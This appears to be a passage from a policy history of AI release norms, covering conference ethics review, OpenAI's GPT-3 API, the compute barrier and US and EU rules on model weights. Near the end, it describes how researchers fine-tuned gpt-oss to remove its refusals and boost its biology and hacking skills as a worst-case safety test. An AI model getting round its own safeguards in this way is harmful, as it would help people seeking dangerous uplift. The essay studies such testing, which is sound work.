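Kapoor and colleagues cite Shevlane and Dafoe and consider much the same facts: what attackers could do anyway, whether a defence exists, and how easily people can adopt it. Their results are also compatible. In 2024, open models posed little marginal risk from flaws in code, which programmers can patch, but a lot from fake sexual images, which do their damage through people's relationships and reputations and were hard to defend against. One would expect this difference from Shevlane and Dafoe's main claim. The gains in competition and science don't contradict that claim either, since Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately left such benefits out.

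Shevlane's colleagues also consider restriction insufficient. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a paper partly from GovAI, that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as more developers build it, and that such control blocks good uses as well as bad ones. They called for adaptation alongside control. Toner favours keeping the newest models private for a while, and Shevlane and Dafoe had suggested that researchers release defensive tools first.

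Even the companies that disagreed over open weights in July 2026 agreed on some of these points. The open letter acknowledged "real and distinct risks", according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). Anthropic didn't sign it, but Amodei denied ever seeking a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). He wants the law to require safety tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, while the signers warned against premature restrictions.

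## Publication rules at AI conferences and research bodies since 2019

The students and companies that rebuilt GPT-2 in 2019 broke no rule, because AI researchers had no agreed rules about what to hold back. Between 2019 and 2022 several groups tried to write some, mostly through conferences. AI researchers publish mainly at large, peer-reviewed annual conferences such as NeurIPS. An acceptance helps authors get jobs and promotions, so a conference can set demanding requirements. But it can't keep a result secret, since authors often post the same paper on a public preprint site, which conferences generally tolerate.

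### The Partnership on AI and the CTRL consultation

An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argued that the next task after GPT-2 was to develop a consensus on publication norms. The Partnership on AI, whose members include companies and many non-profits, was an obvious place to start. It can't impose a policy on its members, but it can bring their staff together, as it did at a dinner on high-stakes research in March 2019. The guests disagreed about whether companies should check papers for malicious uses before publishing them. But according to a Partnership staff member whom Shevlane interviewed, one guest who had recently designed the review process at a major company laboratory left keen to look into adding such a check.

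Later that year Salesforce consulted the Partnership before it released the language model CTRL. Salesforce's paper called this "pre-release review from experts at the Partnership on AI" and suggested that it brought in values from across society. But according to interviews in Shevlane's thesis, the Partnership had no procedure for consulting its member organisations, so Salesforce dealt only with its staff. The staff gave Salesforce a list of questions they had been working on, such as why the researchers might, in a year's time, regret publishing. Salesforce's researchers answered the questions with an in-house ethics team and sent back a summary of their conclusions. The Partnership's staff signed non-disclosure agreements and did not recommend releasing the model. They also asked Salesforce to make clear in its draft that it had consulted staff and not the member organisations.

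Shevlane calls the process "private, structured self-reflection". His account of the meetings comes mainly from one member of the Partnership's staff, but when he asked the Salesforce researchers for their answers to the questions, they told him the answers were confidential, which supports his account. The questions may have helped Salesforce think, but outsiders could not judge the quality of its thinking.

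The Partnership went on to consult more widely. In May 2020 it held two public meetings with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, which recommended, among other things, tools to help with publication decisions, a network of peers and compulsory impact statements. A year later the Partnership on AI published its own six recommendations, two for each of three groups:

- Researchers should report what their paper adds, what might follow from it and how much computing it took. They should also discuss such consequences with colleagues as a matter of routine.
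- Research leaders should review the consequences of a project early, while it is still easy to change, and praise people who point out possible harms.
- Conferences and journals should have peer reviewers assess how well authors discuss consequences. A separate group of experts should decide what to do about papers that look dangerous.

Reporting the computing used gives an idea of what an attacker would have to spend to train a similar model. The last recommendation separates grading an author's honesty about risks from rejecting risky papers, because authors will hide the risks if the same reviewers do both. The separate experts could ask for part of a paper to be left out, delay some of the material, or limit the code to people they have vetted. The Partnership wanted such measures only in rare cases. It also warned that a list of possible misuses might give criminals ideas.

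It suggested that AI might need an advisory body like the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. But it acknowledged that the board had once recommended removing parts of some research and then reversed itself after the authors revised the manuscript, so no one learned whether they would have complied.

The white paper acknowledges feedback from Shevlane, but its recommendations don't cite the 2020 Oxford paper. Both consider what attackers could do with a publication, and the recommendations also draw on biosecurity, computer security and other work on openness in AI. Shevlane may have influenced the white paper in conversation, but the citations provide no evidence that the Oxford paper's argument influenced it.

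### What NeurIPS asked of authors

The best-known experiment took place at NeurIPS, and the idea behind it is older than the Oxford paper. In 2018 Brent Hecht and colleagues complained that computing papers mentioned the benefits of new technology and left out the harms. They proposed using peer review to make authors discuss both. An organiser of NeurIPS 2020 told Shevlane that a colleague had shown them this proposal and that it made a lot of sense to them. The organisers also had a problem left over from the previous year, when people on Twitter attacked papers that the conference had already accepted, including one that generated a picture of a person's face from a recording of their voice.

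Every paper submitted in 2020 had to include a section on its broader impact, covering possible consequences for society, "both positive and negative". The section didn't count towards the page limit, and researchers doing very theoretical work could write that it did not apply to them. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara et al., 2021) notes that authors got little official guidance. The organiser told Shevlane that the lack of guidance was deliberate, because they expected the first year's statements to serve as precedents.

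Technical reviewers read the statement, but a poor statement alone was not grounds for rejection. They could also flag a paper for ethical concerns, and if it was otherwise likely to be accepted, it went to a group of ethics advisers. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) report in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* that the advisers received 13 papers. The conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data.

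Dafoe was one of Prunkl's co-authors, and his centre, GovAI, published a guide to writing the statements. So people close to the Oxford paper helped with the experiment, although others started it.

The next year's organisers changed the rules because authors had asked for more guidance and more flexibility:

| | NeurIPS 2020 | NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| What authors provided | A separate section on benefits and harms | A checklist that asked whether they had discussed harms, with the discussion anywhere in the paper |
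| What ethics reviewers read | Flagged papers that were likely to get in | All flagged papers |
| Accepted only after changes | 7 | 8 |
| Rejected on ethical grounds | 4 | 1 |

The 2021 conference recruited 105 ethics reviewers. Its organisers described the reviewers' work as educational, meant to encourage authors to reflect on their research rather than to police submissions. The conference's rejection of nearly 7,000 papers for academic reasons supports that description.

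Other conferences soon adopted parts of the system. By spring 2022 the main conferences on natural language processing asked for some kind of impact statement and ran ethics reviews. ICML, another large general conference, expected authors to point out the risks of their work. ICLR and the computer vision conference CVPR encouraged authors to discuss ethics but did not require it.

### What the statements contained

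For *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the 2020 proceedings. The average statement was 169 words long, and some consisted of the words "Not applicable". About 10% of the papers effectively opted out, though this figure depends on how the team classified some ambiguous short statements. A quarter of the theory papers opted out, compared with 1% of the papers on the social aspects of machine learning.

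The team also found that authors wrote more about benefits than harms. The average statement contained 4.6 words related to "positive" and 3.6 related to "negative". This is a crude measure, because an author who writes that the work has no negative effects adds to the negative count. Nanayakkara's group instead read a sample of 300 statements and sorted the consequences by theme. The themes included privacy, jobs, the environment and the reliability of AI systems.

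Some authors took the statements seriously. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 had the longest, at 4,337 words. Others resented having to write them, and one researcher answered a 2020 survey with "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Ashurst and colleagues concluded that authors needed better incentives and clearer guidance, but thought that one year, with few examples to follow, was too short to show what the statements could achieve.

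### Why peer review was a weak lever

Shevlane studied why NeurIPS didn't use its power over papers to slow the spread of dangerous techniques, as a conference could have done. He interviewed 42 people for his thesis as a whole, including one NeurIPS organiser, and made notes on 14 papers and their ethics reviews.

The reviews he read were mostly about wording. One paper described a program that identifies chess players from their style of play, and implied that the method might also identify people from other behaviour, such as their writing. The conference asked the authors to address this danger. They added a section arguing that researchers should study such identification in a harmless game before somebody develops it for riskier purposes, and the conference accepted the paper with its method unchanged. In another case, a reviewer objected that a paper on text generation treated misuse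 too lightly, and the authors copied the reviewer's phrase "extremely complex socio-technical problem" into their text.

Shevlane blames the institution of peer review more than the reviewers. Conferences judge papers one at a time, but most dangerous abilities grow out of many papers. A 1986 paper introduced the standard method for training neural networks, but no reviewer could have foreseen its importance, which became clear only decades later, once researchers could combine the method with other techniques and far more computing power. For much the same reason, Shevlane and Dafoe had advised researchers in 2020 to judge whole lines of research, which peer review makes very hard. In one ICLR submission, researchers wrote that highly general AI might escape human control. A reviewer asked them to address the implications of their specific paper, and they replaced the warning with a statement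 that they could foresee no negative social impact.

Authors also want their papers accepted, so they have good reason to avoid saying anything a reviewer might dispute. One academic told Shevlane that people therefore kept to safe subjects such as climate change and unemployment. Researchers at companies may have been even more careful, since several people suspected that lawyers and publicity staff checked their statements.

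Rejection is too severe a penalty for conferences to use often. If the danger lies in making AI more capable, the most dangerous papers will often be the best ones, and a conference that rejected them would lose its purpose. For example, NeurIPS gave the GPT-3 paper a Best Paper award, although OpenAI was worried that the model could be misused.

Even conscientious researchers have little influence over how others use their work after publication. They don't know who is reading their paper or what those readers are building, and they can't make anyone stop.

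In 1939, physicists tried to use a journal to delay the publication of research, which NeurIPS avoided doing. Leo Szilard feared that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb, and he and other physicists agreed that authors would send new papers on nuclear fission to the *Physical Review*, which would record the date of arrival and publish them later. The authors could then still prove that they had made a discovery first. The plan failed when a French team published the key result in *Nature*. An AI conference could also record who was first, but it would need the cooperation of far more research groups than Szilard did.

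Shevlane's criticism is convincing if the aim is to stop dangerous techniques from spreading, which he had studied with Dafoe. It applies less to the organisers' own aim of changing how researchers think, and he acknowledges that he didn't measure this. Ethics review also seems better suited to harm done during the research. For example, reviewers asked one team to explain how it had treated the monkeys whose brain activity it recorded, which the team knew and could simply add to the paper.

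### The Stanford proposal for a review board

In May 2022 four Stanford researchers proposed a body that would deal with models instead of papers. In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models* (Liang, Bommasani et al., 2022), they worried that every developer of large general-purpose models set its own release policy. Meta and the group EleutherAI favoured broad release, OpenAI offered an API, and Google and DeepMind had published only papers about their largest models. The researchers thought that one careless release could harm everybody, and that developers were wasting effort by learning the same lessons separately.

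Their board would handle requests from researchers who wanted to study a model:

1. A developer announces which models are available and what research it considers most important.
2. A researcher sends in a proposal of two or three pages, stating what kind of access the project needs and how the researcher will manage the risks.
3. At least three members of the board review it, including the developer.
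4. The board recommends approving, rejecting or deferring the request.
5. The developer makes the final decision. If it goes against the board, other people can see that it did.

Norms would develop from a series of such decisions, much as judges develop the law case by case. This would avoid several weaknesses of conference review, because the board would act before the researcher received anything and would know who wanted the model and why. It could also grant partial access, such as letting a researcher work with the weights on the developer's own computers.

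The proposal's weak point is that the board couldn't stop a developer from publishing its weights or refusing access to all outsiders. The only penalty would be embarrassment. The board also wouldn't cover commercial products. Liang and colleagues accepted these limits because they wanted to start small and needed developers to take part.

The proposal cites Shevlane's 2022 chapter on structured access, thanks him for comments, and treats API access as one form of structured access, which shows the influence of his later idea. It does not cite the 2020 paper, but it takes up one concern of the earlier debate, that a sufficiently detailed paper could be as useful to a rich attacker as the model itself. Its authors thought that papers in practice left out too much for that.

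### Safety and competition in companies' decisions

Companies have more power over their researchers' papers than any conference does. Large laboratories review papers internally before publication and can block them. They also employ lawyers, policy staff and publicists, who tend to be more nervous about a release than the researchers. Shevlane thinks this helps explain why so many companies held models back after GPT-2.

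Companies had different reasons for withholding AI systems. In January 2020 Google kept back the weights of a chatbot, citing problems with safety and bias. Facebook withheld a program that played poker better than any human, reportedly because people could have used it to cheat online. This concern seems real, since the program was hardly central to Facebook's business. According to an OpenAI employee, NVIDIA withheld the weights of its large language model to avoid bad publicity. That motive isn't quite the same as wanting to prevent harm, although it had the same effect.

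OpenAI's handling of GPT-3 is harder to classify. It delayed the paper because researchers there feared speeding up progress in AI before the world was ready. But a delay that slows everyone else down also protects a company's lead, and OpenAI was soon selling access to the model. It also didn't publish the training data, and Shevlane couldn't tell whether OpenAI was worried about copyright or wanted to make the model harder to copy. Competition is a much less likely motive for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that decided in 2018 to keep its research private by default.

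Internal review can also suppress research that the public ought to see. In 2020 Google's reviewers asked Timnit Gebru, a researcher at the company, to hold off publishing a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said the paper did not yet meet its academic standards, but many outsiders suspected that the company wanted to avoid the subject. Gebru left Google over the dispute.

The Partnership on AI admitted in 2021 that it is difficult to tell whether a company is withholding research for safety or to protect its intellectual property. Shevlane observed that by 2022 many large companies had stopped giving reasons when they kept a language model private. The Partnership suggested that authors could disclose their funding and any changes their employer had made to a paper. These disclosures would help readers judge published papers, but readers still wouldn't learn about papers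 that companies had blocked.

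## Why AI companies came to offer models through APIs

OpenAI put its paper on GPT-3 online in May 2020 and began offering the model through an API on 11 June. Customers sent in text and got GPT-3's continuation back. In its announcement, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for choosing an API over open source. The income would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. An API would also let smaller organisations use the models, which were so large that hardly anyone except big companies could have run them. And OpenAI could cut off customers who misused a model, which it could not do once people had downloaded it.

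The model's size explains why OpenAI offered an API but not why it withheld the weights, since it could have released them as well. The other two reasons do explain this, because freely available weights would have taken away paying customers and let anyone ignore OpenAI's rules. OpenAI therefore had both a commercial and a safety motive for withholding the weights, and the decision alone is not enough to determine which mattered more.

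### From an internal tool to a product

According to an OpenAI employee whom Shevlane interviewed for his thesis, researchers built the API around January 2020 for their own colleagues. They had earlier put GPT-2 on the company's messaging system as a chatbot and noticed that they learned more about a model when more people tried it. Staff soon realised that GPT-3 might be good enough to sell. Microsoft had invested \$1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and the employee mentioned this agreement when explaining that the company had "a slight incentive to try and make some money". Training was also expensive. VentureBeat reported an estimate of more than \$12 million for GPT-3.

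Another employee saw the API as "following up on some unfinished business from GPT-2". In 2019, outsiders could study the full GPT-2 only if OpenAI trusted them with a copy, and it trusted very few. With GPT-3, researchers could run experiments through the API without a copy of the model. But Shevlane cautions that OpenAI may have offered the API mainly as a business strategy, with protection against misuse as a bonus.

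Safety and business goals did conflict over publicity. Researchers who worried about speeding up progress in AI wrote what the first employee called "a really big, dull paper", and OpenAI published no blog post about it. But OpenAI needed customers for its API. In mid-July early users posted examples of GPT-3 writing working code, and within about ten days tweets about it rose from almost none to around 900 every three hours. Several safety researchers left OpenAI later that year to start Anthropic. Many outsiders guessed that they disliked OpenAI's commercial turn, usually citing the API, though the researchers did not say so publicly. Anthropic later also sold its models through an API.

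### What OpenAI allowed and what it caught

At first only approved customers could use the API. Before a customer launched an application, OpenAI reviewed how risky it was, who would use it and how the customer would deal with misuse. OpenAI was especially wary of applications that let people generate any text. A chatbot that answered only mathematics questions was probably acceptable. To build one, the developer could place a few examples above each user's question, in the hope that GPT-3 would continue the pattern. In one of the examples, the chatbot would decline to answer a question about politics. OpenAI could check that the developer sent the examples every time.

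Rules this detailed made sense because OpenAI could enforce them. With GPT-2, it could only choose which model sizes to release and when, so it had mostly discussed broad dangers such as fake news. In the GPT-3 rules, OpenAI also treated medical diagnosis, extracting personal information and sorting tweets by political sentiment as risky. Shevlane suspects that people first consider which risks they can address, and that this shapes which ones they discuss.

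By March 2021 GPT-3 was writing about 4.5 billion words a day, far too many for staff to read, so OpenAI used other programs to look for forbidden text. The following month it emerged that some players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on GPT-3, were generating sexual stories about children. OpenAI's monitoring had detected this, and the company asked the game's developers to add a filter. Some players complained that the filter invaded their privacy and blocked innocent phrases such as "8-year-old laptop".

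OpenAI had missed a student's experiment the previous summer. Liam Porr of the University of California, Berkeley, had no access to GPT-3, but he found a PhD student who did and who was willing to run his prompts. For two weeks he posted about one GPT-3-written self-help article a day, and one reached the top of the technology forum Hacker News. He then chose to stop. The articles looked harmless, and OpenAI couldn't tell from the text that Porr was deceiving readers by not disclosing that GPT-3 had written them.

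Two years of running the API changed OpenAI's view of the dangers. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of actors from misusing GPT-3. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but it also found people advertising dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. It had limited the length of GPT-3's answers because earlier propagandists had written long articles. A trial of longer answers suggested that the limit had hardly affected how often people broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts that drew attention to misleading material might be the greater risk, much as Eric Zelikman had argued about GPT-2 in 2019.

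This experience supports Shevlane's argument that developers should keep the ability to change their rules, because they can't foresee how people will misuse a model. It is weaker evidence of how much harm the API prevented, because OpenAI gave no figure more exact than "hundreds" and could count only the people it had caught. A careful propagandist might have escaped notice as easily as Porr did.

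### The compute barrier

OpenAI's rules mattered only as long as nobody could download an equivalent model. GPT-3 was much harder to copy than GPT-2, mainly because training it took over a hundred times as much computation. Shevlane calls this protection a "compute moat".

| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| Calculations in training (estimated) | $2.5 \times 10^{21}$ | $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ |
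| Time until anyone could download a comparable model | 4 to 7 months | At least 21 months |

The most prominent attempt to copy GPT-3 came from EleutherAI, a loose group of researchers that Connor Leahy helped to lead. Leahy had kept his copy of GPT-2 to himself in 2019. But he thought later versions of GPT-3 could be very dangerous, and he wanted researchers without much money to be able to study how it worked. GPT-2 fitted on a single graphics processor, but the group had to split its copy of GPT-3 across many machines, which took several good engineers. Google's free computing programme, which had supported the copies of GPT-2, couldn't provide enough processors.

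By December 2020 EleutherAI was ready to give up. Then CoreWeave, a former Bitcoin-mining company moving into cloud computing, offered its processors in return for help testing them. A worldwide chip shortage delayed many of the processors CoreWeave had ordered. EleutherAI released a model with 6 billion parameters in the summer of 2021 and one with 20 billion in February 2022, still about a ninth of GPT-3's size.

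The cost of computing kept most people from building a rival to GPT-3, but a few rich companies could afford to. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, describes a rush of models of GPT-3's size that began about a year after GPT-3, from companies in the United States, Britain, China, Israel and South Korea. Any of these companies could have undermined OpenAI's rules by publishing its model's weights, but they too chose to keep their weights private, and the largest language model that people could freely download in early 2022 was EleutherAI's.

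Customers had practical reasons to accept this. Leahy told Shevlane that just running GPT-3 would take hardware costing hundreds of thousands of dollars. GPT-3 also needed less adapting than earlier models. A company that wanted translations could put a few examples in its request. Earlier, it would have had to fine-tune its own copy of a model. Because the API was the easiest way to use GPT-3, OpenAI probably came under less pressure to publish the weights.

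The API let OpenAI control how customers used GPT-3, but not how rivals used the research behind it. The GPT-3 paper and related work at OpenAI showed that language models improve predictably with more data, parameters and computation. Leahy thought that nearly all the damage from GPT-3 came from publishing this finding. Several Chinese groups soon built similar models. One employee had expected the barrier created by the API to last "a year, at best". It lasted longer than that, but it was temporary, as the employee had predicted.

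### Other companies follow

Cohere and AI21 also trained models similar to GPT-3 and sold access through APIs, with rules much like OpenAI's. Shevlane noticed that AI21's terms of use often linked the company's own name to OpenAI's charter. The mistake suggests that whoever wrote the terms was consulting OpenAI's documents. OpenAI had also shown that hosted language models could be a viable business, which gave both companies a reason not to publish their models' weights.

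The three companies published joint principles in OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (June 2022). They advised providers to prohibit harmful uses such as spam and fraud, and to enforce their rules with filters, limits on requests and approval of applications. They also advised providers to document their models' weaknesses and share what they learned about misuse. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft sent supportive statements. The three companies based the principles on their experience with APIs, but hoped that developers who open-sourced their models would find them useful too. That seems optimistic for the rules on enforcement, since a developer can't limit requests to a model that runs on somebody else's computer. The principles also gave outsiders no way to check whether a company was following them.

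In October 2023, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* listed seven developers that did not release the weights of their flagship models: AI21, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Inflection and OpenAI. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 that year, it also withheld many details of the design and training data, giving competition and safety as its main reasons. Yet it had released the weights of Whisper, its speech-recognition model. Companies seem to be most protective of the models they sell, but these are usually also their most capable models, so either competition or safety could explain the pattern.

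### A practice before it had a name

The idea of structured access came too late to have led OpenAI to build its API. Shevlane's handbook chapter, *Structured Access* (2022), appeared as a preprint in January 2022, 19 months after the API launched and two years after OpenAI's researchers had started using the API. Shevlane described an existing practice, which he called an "emerging paradigm". He gave GPT-3 as an early example and acknowledged that OpenAI's reasons were partly commercial. He also mentioned a Google image-recognition service that could identify only a particular set of celebrities, and only for certain customers. He gave the practice a name, explained why it limits misuse better than selective publication does, and proposed ways to improve it.

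OpenAI had worried publicly about the misuse of language models since February 2019, and it explained the API by its experience with GPT-2. The 2020 paper on the offense–defense balance could in principle have influenced the API's launch, since Shevlane and Dafoe had presented it four months earlier. People at OpenAI and Oxford already knew one another. Dafoe and Garfinkel had contributed to a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI with Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy team, and Shevlane learned much of what he wrote about the API from OpenAI's staff. The two groups probably influenced each other, but the clearest evidence is that OpenAI's practice shaped Shevlane's theory.

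Neither Shevlane nor the term "structured access" appears in OpenAI's launch announcement, its 2022 account of misuse or the joint principles. This is weak evidence against his influence, because companies rarely cite research in their announcements. The system card, or risk report, in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is a better test because it has 105 references. They include a paper Dafoe co-wrote on developing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones, and older work by Nick Bostrom, but nothing by Shevlane. The system card nevertheless describes automated checks on what people write, followed by warnings, suspensions and bans, all of which Shevlane would call use controls. OpenAI was evidently reading research from Oxford, but its references on releasing models include its own reports on GPT-2 and on misuse.

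Shevlane's term caught on more among researchers who write about access. The Stanford proposal for a review board used it in 2022, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* still credited it to him in October 2026.

### Hosted and open models side by side

In a comment to the US government on open weights, OpenAI (2024) defended both releasing models for download and offering them through an API. It accepted that people benefit from downloadable models, for example by studying how they work inside, but argued that hosting its flagship models had let it deal with dangers it discovered after release. Its main example was an operation with Microsoft to cut off state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. With the weights, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines, and OpenAI could not have cut off their access. OpenAI didn't say in the comment how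 much losing access hindered them.

It also advised developers of open-weight models to test the altered versions that a malicious user might create. If a model proved severely dangerous, its developer could warn the operators of essential infrastructure or limit access through an API before releasing it widely. OpenAI compared this to "responsible disclosure" of software flaws, the phrase it had used about GPT-2. The comparison works better here because the developer can warn specific defenders, such as a power company or a hospital. But a warning helps only if the defender can act on it, and this was the condition Shevlane and Dafoe had most doubted.

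OpenAI resumed publishing the weights of language models in August 2025, with gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, it ran the kind of test it had recommended. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who has expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing but cannot build such a model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, the researchers trained the larger model to stop refusing harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero, and trained it further in biology and hacking.

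Even after this training, the model did worse overall than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level. In biology, a High rating means that a model could meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat. On outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, the altered model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1, an open-weight rival. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that the model did not reach High in either biology or cybersecurity.

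Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add slightly to what people could do in biology with open-weight models. They may have overstated the difference, since they gave the rival models no malicious training. Judging a release by how much it adds to existing models is an argument from marginal risk, which can miss dangers that build up over many releases that each add little. OpenAI's High level is some protection, because it rules out releasing a model that reaches it, however little that model adds to what its rivals can do. But the level itself depends on how much a model helps novices beyond what they could already get, so it may also shift as other models improve.

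Meta, the publisher of Llama, has also mixed the two approaches. In 2022 it gave outsiders no access to its video generator, Make-A-Video, and by 2026 it had both closed and open models.

Anthropic has varied the access it gives to its hosted models. In April 2026 it limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic could redirect these requests only because it hosted the model. In 2019, OpenAI could hold back GPT-2's dangerous abilities only by releasing a smaller model that was worse at nearly everything.

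## Access and model weights in government policy since 2023

Companies made almost all the release decisions described so far without asking any government. Since 2023 governments have taken more interest, but have mostly asked for information or a chance to test models. The few measures that restricted access applied to closed models, because a government can still control weights that only one company holds.

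| Measure | Trigger | What developers had to do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order, October 2023 | Training with over $10^{26}$ operations, or over $10^{23}$ on mainly biological data | Report training plans, safety tests and protection of the weights | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US export rule, January 2025 | A closed model trained with over $10^{26}$ operations and stronger than the best open-weight model | Get a licence before sending the weights to companies outside the US and 18 allies | Abandoned in May 2025 |
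| EU AI Act, 2024 | Any general-purpose model, with extra duties above $10^{25}$ operations | Document the model; for the largest, also assess risks and report incidents | Duties began in August 2025 |
| UK testing agreements, since 2023 | The company's consent | Let a government institute test models, often before release | Voluntary |
| US export directive, June 2026 | Two named Anthropic models | Get a licence before any foreigner used them | Lifted after 18 days |
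| US frontier review, 2026 | A closed model with leading abilities and national security risks | Offer the government up to 30 days' early access | Voluntary; open models exempt |

### The US order of October 2023

President Biden's order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), concerned *dual-use foundation models*. These are large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons or by automating cyberattacks. The definition covered models even if they had safeguards against such uses.

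Companies had to tell the government about their training plans, the results of their safety tests, who held the weights and how they protected them. Until officials could work out a better criterion, this duty applied to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, roughly 320 times as many as GPT-3. It applied whether a company planned to sell access through an API or publish the weights. The order did not forbid publication, so a company could have reported an alarming test result and then put the weights online.

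The order gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public about open weights and write a report. It mentioned the benefits to innovation and the danger that users would remove a model's safeguards. Neither structured access nor marginal risk appears in the order's definitions or in its section on open weights.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed another, which described some existing AI policies as barriers to innovation and called for an action plan within 180 days.

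### The Commerce Department's report on open weights

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, published the report that Biden had ordered, having received 332 public comments. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) concluded that the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. NTIA's *FACT SHEET* (2024) presented this position more favorably, as support for making powerful models widely available, though its advice against restrictions covered only models that already existed.

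The agency based its analysis on marginal risk. For a danger to count, it had to pass three comparisons:

1. Publishing the weights makes the danger greater than it would be with a closed model.
2. The danger is greater than with search engines, other technology and smaller AI models.
3. Future open-weight models would add to what people can already do with the ones they have downloaded.

NTIA included the third comparison because a restriction works best on models that are still private. But the comparison can miss the danger of many small additions, which Shevlane and Dafoe had warned of. NTIA partly anticipated this problem, writing that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

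NTIA also recognised that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so evidence for restricting a model might emerge only after its release. It therefore proposed monitoring the strongest closed models for early signs of danger, since open-weight models tend to match them within months or years. Officials would compare this evidence with thresholds set in advance and restrict access if a model crossed one.

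An appendix illustrates this with a language model that helps people build a weapon. The recommended response depends on how much training a person needs and how hard the materials are to get. If someone with a specialised master's degree could build the weapon with supplies that specialist shops sell without legal restrictions, the template suggests that the government should consider restricting either the model or the materials. If the materials are already heavily regulated, it suggests taking no action when building the weapon requires a master's degree, but restricting the model if an average person could succeed. This is close to the Oxford approach, because it considers both who can apply the knowledge and whether society can block the harm another way.

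The report's notes cite Shevlane's 2022 paper for the idea that "structured access" can give different people different levels of access. The report's example is letting vetted researchers have the weights, which is looser than what Shevlane had in mind. The report discusses structured access in only a few sentences and doesn't include it among its three main recommendations.

The idea of marginal risk had much more influence. NTIA cites the paper by Kapoor and colleagues, and its notes quote more than a dozen comments asking for a marginal risk analysis, including ones from Microsoft, Meta, Mozilla and Kapoor's co-author Bommasani. The offense–defense argument would have been most relevant to weapons and cyberattacks, but NTIA's notes on those topics do not cite Shevlane and Dafoe's 2020 paper. They do repeatedly cite the 2023 report by Seger and colleagues, which had applied that paper's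 conditions to open models. Shevlane and Dafoe's argument may have reached NTIA through Seger's report, but the agency used the report mostly for narrower points, such as how easily users can remove safeguards.

### The export rule of January 2025 and the action plan

In its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule that mainly concerned chips but also controlled the weights of the most capable closed models. The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model weaker than the best open-weight one.

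A developer would therefore have needed a licence to send the weights of a leading model to one company in India, but could have published the same weights for the whole world. Officials said the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for the time being. There was also a legal reason, since US export rules generally don't apply to software that anyone may freely download. The exemption for weaker closed models followed the marginal-risk argument, because withholding a model from a foreign company achieves little if the company can download a better one.

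In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. So the United States never tested whether such a control on weights would work.

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, left developers to decide whether to publish their weights, but said the government should create a supportive environment for those who did. It gave many of the reasons for open weights, such as the needs of start-ups, researchers, and businesses with data too sensitive to send to another company. It also argued on geopolitical grounds that the leading open-weight models should be American, because such models could become global standards. The passage on open models doesn't discuss whether they would help attackers more than defenders. The plan called for the government to promote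 openness, which NTIA had treated a year earlier as a balance of risks and benefits to keep under review.

### The EU's partial exemption for open-source models

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024. Since August 2025 companies that offer a new general-purpose model in the EU have had to:

- write technical documentation for regulators
- give information to businesses that build on the model
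- have a policy for respecting copyright
- publish a summary of the training data

Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements if the weights, the design and instructions for use are public. The copyright policy and the training summary are still required because weights don't reveal what data a developer used.

To qualify for the exemption, a model needs a licence that lets people freely use, change and share it. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that forbid commercial use or impose special terms on companies with very many users. Meta's Llama licences include the second restriction, so many models that people call open source don't qualify.

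The exemption also ends when a model poses *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes if training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents, whether or not it publishes the weights. The threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's order. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, published in July 2024, with about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations, which is above the European threshold but well below the American one.

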